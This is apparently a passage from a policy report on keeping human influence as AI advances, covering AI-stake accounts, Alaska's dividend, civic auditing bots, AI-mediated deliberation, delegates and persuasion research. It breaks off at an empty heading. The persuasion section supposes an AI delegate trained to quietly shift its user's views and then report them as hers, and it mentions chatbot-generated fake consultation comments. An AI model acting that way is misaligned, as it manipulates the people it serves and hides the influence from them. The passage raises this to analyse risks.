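In 2025, Congress created a small scheme for individual ownership, called "Trump Accounts", for children. The government puts $1,000 into an account for each US citizen born between 2025 and 2028, as Reuters' *Anthropic's Tom Brown plans to donate to Trump's investment accounts for kids* (2026) explains. If that $1,000 grew by 5% a year after inflation, the child would have about $2,400 at 18, and paying out 4% of it would give her $96 a year. The accounts would need far larger deposits to replace wages, but they already exist,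 so a later Congress could add to them without designing a new program.

Trump's officials disagree about what to do with any government stakes in AI companies. According to TAG24, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put them into the accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. The choice matters because the government would no longer own the shares under Bessent's plan.

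Anthropic wants to expand accounts of this kind and let them hold stakes in AI companies, whereas the existing ones can hold only index funds. This difference has probably become less important since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, because broad index funds buy shares in large listed companies. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* adds that workers exposed to AI could qualify under Anthropic's plan and could withdraw money while changing careers. The withdrawals are a bigger change, because they would help someone who had just lost her job but might leave her with no shares by the time wages stopped being a realistic source of income for anyone.

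Russia is a warning that ownership can quickly become concentrated after a government gives everyone property. From 1992 its government gave almost every citizen a voucher that could be exchanged for shares in state companies. People were short of money and had little idea what the vouchers were worth, so many sold them for a few dollars or put them into investment funds that collapsed. Within a year or two, factory managers and a few investors had ended up with much of the industry.

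### Company pledges

Companies can also voluntarily promise to share their profits. The best-known design is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020. An AI company would sign a binding commitment to give away part of any profit large enough to be a noticeable share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

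"The Windfall Clause" gives a sample schedule that works like income tax bands. A company keeps all profit up to 0.1% of gross world product, then gives away 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% between 1% and 10%, and 50% above 10%. If the world produced $100 trillion a year, a company with a profit of $200 billion would owe $1 billion, and one with a profit of $3 trillion would owe $409 billion. So the clause would do almost nothing for people who lost their jobs early on, unless AI companies were already making larger profits than any company ever has.

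A pledge also needs somebody who can sue if the company breaks it, and who will still want to when the company is extremely powerful. OpenAI's history is not encouraging. In 2019 it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It dropped the cap in an October 2025 restructuring, after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises far enough.

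A 26 per cent stake in a company like OpenAI is worth a great deal of money. If the company is merely very successful, the foundation may well receive more from this stake than it would have under the old limits. But the limits were meant for the case in which AI produces extremely large profits. The company agreed to them when that case seemed remote and removed them after investors had begun to take it seriously.

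Personal gifts depend even more on the giver. Reuters reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, planned to donate to Trump Accounts, calling this the latest sign of the company's effort to improve relations with the administration. The children who hold the accounts would benefit whatever his reasons, but donations meant to improve relations with one administration may stop when another takes office.

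### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has tested a public dividend longer than anywhere else. In 1976, when the state was about to become rich from oil, its voters amended the constitution to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The amendment forbids the state to spend the principal but does not mention a dividend, which the legislature created later by ordinary law. The state paid the first dividend, $1,000 per resident, in 1982. For most of the following decades, the formula gave residents roughly half of the fund's average earnings over the previous five years.

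People became very attached to it. In 1999 the state held an advisory vote on using part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, and 83% voted against it.

Then the oil price collapsed and the state's deficit passed $3 billion. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the governor could not veto the money because the law had already set it aside for residents.

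In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously. The state constitution generally prevents the legislature from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and the judges held that the 1976 amendment had not exempted the dividend from this rule. The legislature therefore has to approve money for the dividend every year, as it does for schools, and the governor can veto it.

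In 2018, Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to pay the full dividend and refund the cuts. The legislature still did not return to the formula. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982, when $1,000 bought more than three times as much.

The fund has grown to more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. A 4% payout would give each resident more than $4,000, but most of what the state now takes from the fund pays for public services. Alaskans still benefit from that money, since they use those services and pay no state income tax. The dividend has also survived for more than forty years, longer than most government programmes. But the constitution protects only the fund's principal, which has kept growing. It leaves the dividend to ordinary politics, and the dividend shrank as soon as the government needed money. Alaska was also a fairly easy test for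 the dividend, because the state still needed its residents' work.

A country could entrench the payout rule in its constitution as well, but it would be hard to choose a rule that still makes sense after a crash or a boom. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* raises the possibility of contribution rules and dividend formulas that adapt as circumstances change. A rule that adjusts automatically would be better than leaving the adjustment to a governor facing a budget deficit, provided nobody could change the rule quickly.

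### What a cash-transfer trial can measure

The evidence on how cash affects the people who receive it is much better. From 2020 to 2023, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 similar people $50 a month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped fund the study. The economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues found that the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market. Their incomes, excluding the transfers, were about $1,500 a year lower.

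Receiving $12,000 a year led people to work slightly less, but most did not stop working. This result helps predict what a basic income would cost while jobs still exist.

We can't learn from the basic income trial what would happen to people's political power. Everyone in it lived under governments that still needed workers and taxpayers, so both groups had the same protection from being ignored. If a government began to neglect its citizens because it no longer needed them, it would neglect both groups, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the neglect. The payments also came from a charity for a fixed period, so no politician could threaten to cut them off. A larger trial wouldn't solve this, because even if a whole city received a basic income, it would be part of a country that depended on other people's work.

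### Does an income preserve influence?

Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution could make the political problem worse. People who live on wealth handed out by the state depend on it to keep treating them well, even as it comes under pressure to stop. They describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. The government gains economic leverage over people, in addition to their losing economic influence over it.

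Suppose a woman receives $12,000 a year from the state and has no other income. If the government suspends payments to anyone arrested at a protest, she will probably avoid protests. Employers have used the same threat, but a worker can look for another employer, while this woman has only one government. Evidence from oil states also gives some reason to worry about governments that hand out money instead of collecting it.

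On the other hand, people who depend on a payment have a strong reason to vote for it, as Alaskans did in 2018. An income also pays for things that give people influence, such as lawyers, newspapers and union dues. Leaving people without money would make them even weaker, so the objection is better read as a reason to prefer payments that a government can't easily withdraw. That seems to favour people owning capital.

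Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that owning capital wouldn't protect people. When an economy grows very fast, much of the new wealth comes from things that did not exist before, so people who own older assets can keep their property but lose their importance, as many European aristocrats did.

Spending makes the problem worse. If a public fund earns the same return as every other investor but pays out 4% a year while the others reinvest all their profits, its share of the world's capital shrinks by 4% a year and halves in about 17 years. Its dividends could still rise enormously in that time, so the disempowerment would be relative. The fund could slow or stop the decline in its share only by paying out less.

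A fund that buys the whole market can avoid being stuck with old industries. Sanders's tax would likewise apply to each new company that reached $200 million in AI sales. Neither helps if the new wealth appears abroad or in companies that never sell shares. Ownership also gives people less control if they can't follow what is happening. Kulveit and colleagues warn that financial markets might move too quickly for people to take part in them, in which case people would still own companies but would depend on others to manage their holdings.

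### Spreading the control as well as the money

Individual ownership most directly addresses the fear of dependence on the state. If each citizen legally owns her shares, a government that wants to cut her off has to confiscate her property and defend that in court, whereas Alaska's government could leave the dividend out of next year's budget. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine want ownership of the AI economy to spread widely while people's work is still valuable, so that the balance of power doesn't depend only on government redistribution and antitrust law. The obvious way to prevent a repeat of the Russian vouchers is to let people draw the income but not sell the shares.

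The United States has tried this on a smaller scale. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving land and money to new corporations owned by the Native people. There were twelve regional corporations at first, along with many village ones. Each person who enrolled in a regional corporation received 100 shares and could vote on who ran it. Congress banned the sale of the shares for twenty years, and later extended the ban indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Children born after 1971 got no shares of their own unless they inherited some or the corporation decided to issue more, which was the main gap in the design. Any national scheme would have to deal with this from the start, since every citizen's children will need an income too.

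Owning a large share of a company's stock doesn't always bring a large share of its votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but controls more than half of its votes, through special shares that carry ten votes each. A public stake made up of ordinary shares could pay everyone a dividend while leaving the founder in charge. If the public's shares carried enough votes, people could use them, even without jobs, to stop a company from lobbying to abolish the dividend, for example. But someone with one vote in 340 million has little reason to study a merger proposal, so most people would let a fund manager vote for them, who would then have the influence.

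It is important to have several funds. Five funds could each hold a tenth of every AI company, instead of one commission holding half, and each fund's members could elect its board. People could choose a fund and leave it if they disliked how it voted. A president who wanted to control the companies or punish his critics would then have to capture five boards instead of one. The funds would cost more to run than a single commission, and they might compete for members by promising higher payouts, which would shrink their stakes faster. A legislature that could abolish one fund could probably abolish all five, because they would all exist under the same law.

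All of these designs leave voters with a conflict of interest. Windfall Trust suggests that capital accounts could let the typical voter benefit from AI as a stakeholder, and that temporary income support may dampen the political backlash against AI. Dampening it is a drawback if the backlash is one of the few things that might slow automation. A voter whose dividend rises with AI profits has a reason to oppose a tax on computing power, a limit on officials' caseloads or a law that keeps people in charge of hiring. She might be right to take the money, especially if she will lose her job anyway, but she would be less likely to support the other safeguards while there was still time to adopt them.

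## AI tools that help citizens oversee and deliberate

People with a vote and a secure income still need to find out what their government is doing and agree on what to demand from it. Both take more time than most people have. AI tools could search public records for errors and abuse, help large groups reach a common position, or act as delegates for people who can't take part themselves.

### From an expense claim to an official reply

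Members of Brazil's lower house can claim back the cost of meals, fuel, flights and other work expenses, and Congress publishes the claims online. In 2016 three friends raised money from 1,286 people to build Rosie, a program that checked the claims against other public records and flagged signs of abuse, such as very large sums or payments to companies with inactive tax numbers. Anyone could look up the flagged claims on a dashboard.

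Rosie flagged more than 3,000 claims in three months, according to *Bots against corruption*, a study of Brazilian anti-corruption tools. Some receipts showed the equivalent of 12 kilos of food in a single meal. In January 2017, volunteers spent five days checking the findings one by one. The volunteers then sent 587 requests under Brazil's access to information law, questioning 971 payments, according to Odilla and Veloso's *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (2024). *Bots against corruption* gives a lower count of 629 payments, to 216 members.

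The requests overwhelmed the understaffed office that checked expenses. It sent back standard letters telling the group to ask the politicians directly. The group eventually got 62 answers.

The group next turned to prosecutors and the Court of Accounts, which audits federal spending, but learned that an official case required a loss of more than R$10,000 or R$76,000, depending on the procedure. All 513 members of the lower house could have overclaimed by R$9,000 each, a total of R$4.6 million, without any of them facing a case. *Unlocking AI's potential in anti-corruption* (2025), from the corruption research centre U4, adds that Rosie's evidence was often too weak for prosecutors anyway.

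One of Rosie's creators then set up a Twitter account that automatically posted its findings with the politicians' names. Some politicians apologised and promised to pay the money back, but getting anyone to act on suspicious claims was still harder than finding them. The volunteers gradually left, and by July 2021 monthly donations covered only 62% of the R$4,500 needed to keep the project going. According to U4, Rosie is no longer active.

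It is hard to tell how often Rosie was wrong. The volunteers questioned between a fifth and a third of the claims it flagged, depending on which count is right, but they may have dropped some good findings. Error rates matter a lot when most claims are honest. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 claims are improper, and a program catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 900 improper claims and 1,980 honest ones. If it posted them all on Twitter, more than two-thirds of its accusations would be false.

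### The government's own auditor

Brazil's comptroller general, whose office audits the federal government, has had more success with a tool called ALICE. The office has about 1,157 audit staff and roughly 500 tender notices to monitor every day. Borges, Belga and colleagues explain in *ALICE* that the tool searches each notice for clauses that might unfairly exclude competitors, compares prices with past purchases and checks companies against 46 government databases. It then emails alerts to more than 900 users in public bodies, and human auditors decide whether each suspicion is justified. An audit that starts from an alert can take as little as eight days, compared with an average of 400 for a conventional one.

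OECD OPSI's *robot alice bid contract and notice analyser*, an entry in a collection of public-sector innovations, reports that these alerts led agencies to suspend or cancel tenders worth more than R$9.7 billion between 2019 and 2022. The comptroller's own estimate of the financial benefit is much lower, at R$1.3 billion.

Borges and colleagues mention that reducing false alarms made users trust ALICE more, but they don't give a false-alarm rate. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) is testing a separate system, ALICE 360, and claims a "success rate" of 70–75%. However, the TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025) gives the same figure for how well the system reads scanned documents, so the "success rate" may not be the share of findings that are correct.

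ALICE's alerts get a response because they go to people who can stop a purchase. But they don't go to the public, so citizens have to trust the government to investigate itself. Menezes (2022) studied the Court of Accounts' use of such a tool from 2017 to 2020 and found that it had prevented about R$291 million of improper spending but had seldom led to officials being held responsible for fraud or corruption. China's government dropped a similar tool, Zero Trust, which had identified more than 8,700 officials with questionable transactions. According to U4, the government did so to avoid large-scale resistance from the bureaucracy.

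### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

People who agree that something is wrong still have to agree on what to do about it, and good public consultations can be very slow. American patients, doctors and experts took 20 years to work out a fairer way to allocate donated kidneys (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). The political scientist James Fishkin thinks it is hard to combine wide participation, careful discussion and equal influence. For example, an election gives everyone an equal vote but doesn't require discussion, while a citizens' assembly discusses the question carefully but includes very few people.

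Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is meant to ease this trade-off. Suppose nine people disagree about whether to tax companies that replace their staff with AI. Each person writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model uses the paragraphs to draft perhaps 32 group statements. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how much that person would agree with each draft, and ranks the drafts for them accordingly.

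The system then uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election. It can count the votes by the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. If one draft beats all the others, it wins. Sometimes the majorities form a circle, as they did when Ana, Ben and Cleo voted on the empty site. Suppose draft A beats B by 7 votes to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The method also counts A as beating C through B, with a strength of 6, the smaller of the two winning totals in that chain. C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, so it wins.

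The group members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to produce new drafts, and the group ranks those too. Finally, everyone chooses between the original winner and the revised one. In the experiments, this took about 15 minutes per question.

### The 2024 experiment and its critics

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reported results from 5,734 participants. The experiment took place in the UK in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. The groups were less divided afterwards. Results were similar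 in a further sample chosen to represent the British population.

About 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements, a fairly small lead over human mediators. The machine's speed is more important, as the researchers themselves thought, because no human mediator could read 10,000 opinions in an afternoon. But the experiments used small groups that weren't making binding decisions. There still seem to be no independent replications, and several of the machine's developers helped write the 2026 assessment by Tessler and colleagues.

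Critics have objected more to the aim than to the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections. Volpe argued in 2025 that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. The same year, Palomo Hernández pointed out that the choice of training data, goals and voting method builds in a particular view of what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also argued that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political questions.

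The last objection is especially serious for people who are losing bargaining leverage. Dockworkers and port employers could all endorse a statement that ports should "introduce automation responsibly and with respect for workers", and the employers could still automate everything. A statement that "no port may use driverless cranes before 2030" would divide the group, but the union could enforce it.

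An example with invented numbers illustrates Palomo Hernández's point. Eight people give draft A a score of 8 out of 10, and the ninth gives it 1. All nine give draft B a score of 6. A system that adds up the scores picks A, with 65 points against 54, while a system that maximizes the lowest score picks B. Both rules are defensible, and an earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried both kinds. The current version uses rankings, partly because people can exaggerate their scores. Even so, Tessler and colleagues report that it gave minority views more than their proportional weight after it processed the criticisms. Some people would welcome that, but the public should make such a choice knowingly rather than inherit it from a developer.

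### Taiwan's taxi rules

Polis, a simpler tool, has already affected government rules. People submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike, then highlights the statements that divide the groups and those that all the groups support.

In 2015 vTaiwan, a consultation project run by volunteers and the Taiwanese government, used Polis to ask the public about Uber. Participants first split into supporters and opponents of Uber. They kept submitting statements, and some of the new ones about matters such as safety and service quality won broad support from both sides. Officials then discussed the results with Uber and the taxi industry in a public meeting. In 2016 the transport ministry created a new kind of licensed taxi that passengers could book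 through an app and that didn't have to be yellow.

This didn't end the dispute. Uber suspended its service for about two months in 2017 because of heavy fines, and returned by working with licensed car-rental companies. Polis helped people discover what they agreed on, but Taiwan's government had no legal duty to follow the results. The government acted because ministers wanted to, and later consultations had less effect when officials were less interested.

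### Delegates

Reading and voting on hundreds of statements takes time, so most people won't do it often. An AI delegate could do it for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where people's AI delegates discuss questions with one another. A delegate first interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that its notes are sufficient. It writes an opinion for her, ranks the proposed group statements and can add one of its own. She can correct or withdraw anything it has written, and a weekly email shows her one recent contribution that may have misrepresented her.

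At the time of the report, the site had 159 delegates and 2,404 opinions from 140 discussions. The researchers measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions averaged 0.745 when delegates wrote them without consulting their users, and 0.649 when delegates had first interviewed their users about the topic. In the worst case, 36 of 54 delegates began their opinions with the same words, although nearly all had substantial notes on their users.

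Only 33 of the opinions came from interviews on the topic, and the users who agreed to those interviews may already have had more unusual views. Similar wording also doesn't prove that a delegate misrepresented anyone. But longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive, which suggests that delegates were partly filling gaps with the language model's typical output.

Biases that AI delegates share are more dangerous than random mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people would vote 520 to 480 for a new tax. If each person's delegate has a 10% chance of voting the wrong way, the expected result is 516 to 484, and the tax probably still passes. But if only the supporters' delegates make mistakes, at the same 10% rate, because the model is slightly biased against taxes, the tax fails by 468 votes to 532. Low and colleagues describe a standard, proposed by Jarrett and others, under which a delegate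 is faithful if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the person there. In a large group, one delegate's mistake would rarely change the outcome, so somebody has to test the delegates together.

Bargaining would be harder for a delegate than stating an opinion. Suppose a tenant would pay at most £1,000 a month for a flat, and the landlord would accept £900. If the landlord's delegate discovers her limit, it can insist on £1,000, which is £600 a year more than she would pay at the midpoint of £950. Her delegate therefore has to use her limit without revealing it, even to a copy of the same model working for the landlord. It also has to follow her preferences about trade-offs, such as whether she would accept a higher rent for a longer lease, and stop to consult her when necessary. The company that runs it should have no stake in the deal.

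The law would have to settle when an AI delegate's promises bind the person it represents. One sensible rule would let the delegate accept minor terms within limits the person had set and require her signature for everything else. Courts could then treat the delegate as her tool, so it wouldn't need legal personhood.

Even a perfect AI delegate can't give a tenant leverage she doesn't have. If fifty other people want the flat, negotiating well won't get her far. But delegates could make it much easier for people to act together. The tenants of 200 flats with the same landlord could find out in an afternoon how many of them would join a rent strike, and each could promise to join only if 150 others did.

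### Why gradualists want the tools early

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought propose that people start now to build, test and integrate AI tools for collective decision-making. They want tools for working out what is true, making deals and advising decision-makers to be widely used by the time AI is rapidly speeding up research. A society that waited until then would have to rely on untested tools for its most important decisions.

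ALICE's history supports them. In 2016 the comptroller's office had to suspend it because of technical and organisational problems. ALICE needed support from senior managers, a committee of procurement experts and changes to the way auditors worked before it reached 891 users at the end of 2024. The software could have improved much faster, but the office still had to learn how to use it.

People also need time to decide whether they trust such tools. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites research in which some groups were much less willing than others to accept AI in deliberation. If those groups stayed away, a tool meant to widen participation would narrow it. Volunteers who audit politicians' spending are not very representative either. Odilla and Veloso report that at OPS, another Brazilian group that uses bots to help check expenses, about 90% of volunteers were men and 69% had degrees.

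Legal standing probably takes longest, because a legislature has to grant it. Nobody had a legal right to an investigation based on Rosie's findings or to a new rule based on Taiwan's consultation. Governments that still depend on their citizens are more likely to accept such duties.

Tools built early go out of date. The Habermas Machine used a language model that is now several generations old, and an AI delegate that passed its tests last year might behave differently after an update. So it seems wiser to put most of the early effort into things that will outlast any one model, such as open data, trained staff and rules about who has to respond.

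### Persuasion at the public's expense

Governments and companies can buy better AI systems than volunteers can, and use them on the public. U4 describes a Dutch tool for finding benefit fraud that treated low income and dual nationality as signs of risk. It harmed vulnerable people before the authorities withdrew it. Companies can also make genuine opinions harder to find by submitting fake ones. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 US government consultation on internet regulation were fake, and that the broadband industry had funded a campaign behind millions of them. Chatbots can now word every fake comment differently.

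AI systems can also change what people want to say. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

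| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

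The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write replies as short and slow as theirs. Without this restriction, it wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. The restriction cut its checkable claims from around 37 per conversation to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

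In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and conversations with AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a voter who can close the window may not stay for 14 minutes.

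The study is more worrying for tools that people use every week than for one-off conversations with a chatbot. It doesn't show that one such conversation can swing an election. An AI delegate learns its user's views through the kind of long text conversation in which AI was so persuasive. If the provider had trained it to favour some policy, it could shift the user's opinion during the interview and then report that opinion accurately, so the user would find nothing to correct.

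Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, power could go to the companies that supply it, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A company that ran a country's consultations would have similar power over the wording of group statements, and could control the agenda by leaving options out. It could also threaten to withdraw the service from a government that planned to regulate it.

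The same abilities could help small charities compete with richer organisations. People may also learn from the many claims the models make, if those claims are true. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were much less accurate.

Citizens may also stop judging for themselves even if no one manipulates them. Habermolt's email asks a user to review one contribution a week, so if her delegate joins ten discussions, nine may go unread. An AI model chooses which one she sees, and automation bias could lead her to approve it without much thought. For this reason, the founder of OPS leaves some of the auditing to volunteers, telling Odilla and Veloso that he wanted "the spectator to be on the field".

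### Open models, competition, disclosure and a right to a reply

Open models let outsiders check a civic tool. Rosie's code was public, and so are the questions and data from the Habermas Machine experiments. If a city published the model, instructions and voting rule behind a consultation, a university could rerun the same opinions and check whether they produced a similar statement. Experts may still miss a subtle bias in a published model, and somebody has to pay for the computers. But a city with its own copy can keep using the model if the supplier withdraws.

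Competing providers would give people alternatives. A union and an employers' association could each have a different company's system summarise the same consultation, then ask people to examine the differences. But competition may not produce much variety. Habermolt let people bring delegates from outside the site. These presumably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were as alike as those of the site's own delegates, with a similarity of 0.747.

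Disclosure duties would require a tool to identify itself as AI and its provider to reveal who pays for it and what instructions it has. The label probably won't protect people from persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Information about payment and instructions is more useful, because journalists and rivals can act on it. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies would address persuasion more directly, because it was the only measure that removed the AI's lead in persuasiveness. The limit could apply to delegates' interviews and official consultations without restricting chatbots in general. Even a restricted AI would be about as persuasive as a champion debater, so its instructions would still matter.

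A right to an official reply addresses the problem that stopped Rosie. An agency would have to answer a documented finding by a deadline, give reasons, and either correct the error or explain why there was no error. The British government already promises to respond to petitions on Parliament's website that get 10,000 signatures. A reply to an audit finding should depend on the evidence rather than the number of signatures, because an invoice can be forged even if few people have noticed.

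AI-written complaints could overwhelm agencies, because they take almost no effort to produce while replies still take an official's time. One official spending an hour on each of the 971 payments that Rosie's volunteers questioned would have needed about six months. A program could send a hundred times as many complaints in a night. The right would therefore need conditions, such as requiring that a named person has checked each finding and allowing agencies to answer duplicates together. Agencies could use AI to draft replies, provided an official with a manageable caseload took responsibility for them.

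Officials could also comply by sending polite letters that change nothing. The Brazilian activists turned to naming politicians because they wanted investigations and penalties, not just explanations. A stronger version of the right would let citizens appeal an inadequate reply to an independent auditor, who could combine small losses that fit the same pattern, such as R$9,000 claims from hundreds of politicians, into a case large enough to investigate.

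## Whether extra time leads to preparation or delay

Most of the safeguards described so far are slow to build. OQ waited more than five years for a ruling on her credit score, and a public wealth fund built from savings could still be small after twenty years. Gradualists want a longer transition partly for this reason, but a society can let the extra years pass without building any safeguards.

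### Why institutions need a head start

The case for buying time is that technology can speed up much more than institutions can. In a paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Faster technological progress would not make court cases, terms of office or professional training ten times shorter.

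MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for much more capable AI to solve. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for new medicines if AI will soon do it far faster. Institutions are harder to leave until they are needed, because treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, even if AI could design them well. Someone might also seize power with the help of moderately capable AI, and the more capable AI that came later would then work for them.

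Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Forethought gives the example of the United States and China each promising to share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. A country may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them, so both could gain by signing now. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. If they do sign beforehand, the winner must still keep its promise, which is the commitment problem again. A slower transition prolongs the uncertainty only if neither side pulls clearly ahead.

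### A model of the window

The following model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a safeguard takes b years to build and the window lasts w years. People start work after a share a of the window has passed, which leaves them (1 − a)w years. They finish in time if

(1 − a)w ≥ b

If a safeguard takes 12 years to put in place, people can't finish it in a 10-year window, even if they start on the first day. In a 30-year window, they can finish it if they start by year 18. Starting halfway through would leave enough time, with 15 years remaining, but waiting until 70% of the window has passed would leave only 9.

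Slow safeguards therefore need a longer window, but the extra time does not help if people delay starting by the same amount. A government that always waits until ten years before the end will have ten years to prepare, whether the window lasts 15 years or 50.

The AI Futures Project recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which would leave little slack. If safeguards must be finished before superintelligence arrives, work on one that takes 12 years to build would have to start by 2028 even with the delay, and there would not be enough time to build it without the delay.

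Opponents can also make the work take longer. AI companies will probably have more to spend on lobbying every year. If each year of waiting added three months to the work, people who started halfway through the 30-year window would need 15 years and 9 months but have only 15 years. The latest possible start would move from year 18 to about year 14.

Starting at once also has a drawback, because finished safeguards decay. Rules and tools go out of date, and a later government may cut the inspectors' budget. If people finish a safeguard in year 12 and it works for 15 years, it fails in year 27. They then have only three years to build another, which isn't enough unless they have already started.

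The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody knows w, so people can't tell whether 30% or 70% of the window has gone. Its value probably also differs between safeguards. Dockworkers may lose their leverage as soon as driverless cranes are good enough, while soldiers and voters keep theirs for longer. This uncertainty is a good reason to start early, even if starting ten years too soon wastes some effort, because starting a year too late may be impossible to put right.

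### If change is slow anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the window for preparation to be long even if nobody slows AI down. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing new AI methods from the much slower work of turning them into products and reorganising firms around them. Electricity, one of their main precedents, did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around production lines.

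They see the same lag in AI. They listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, for example in criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. These figures are from early in the technology's spread, so they are better evidence of how adoption begins than of what it will look like in the 2030s.

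Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience rather than restrictions on AI. By resilience they mean preparing to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them. Many of their proposals would be useful whichever forecast is right, including protecting the free press, bringing more technical experts into government and setting up early-warning systems. They admit that promoting open models and competition among regulators could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They wrote mainly about catastrophes, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they say that resilience also matters for more diffuse risks. Gradual disempowerment is presumably one of these.

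The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that governments probably can't gain much time, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions might therefore gain a few months, and governments that wanted more would need increasingly intrusive powers. This is a serious objection to one country slowing down alone, but a weaker one to a joint American and Chinese slowdown, which would be much harder to arrange.

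Building resilience is sensible when people can't agree on a forecast. But the history of electricity is weaker evidence than it seems for expecting people to use extra time well. Factory owners used the forty-year shift to electric power to redesign their factories because doing so made them money, and few people will make much money by building safeguards. Slow change also gives people no obvious moment to start preparing. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "boiling the frog" problem and suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

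Slides for Narayanan's talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, which the World Bank published, sum up preparedness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." But in their essay on government intervention, Narayanan and Kapoor call policy on resilience "underwhelming" and blame an American government in which too many people can block a decision and procedures have multiplied. Resilience needs Congress, many agencies and outside organisations to work together, whereas a president can restrict AI companies more or less alone. So even if they are right that the transition will be slow, the work may start late and take longer than it should.

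### A short pause near the end

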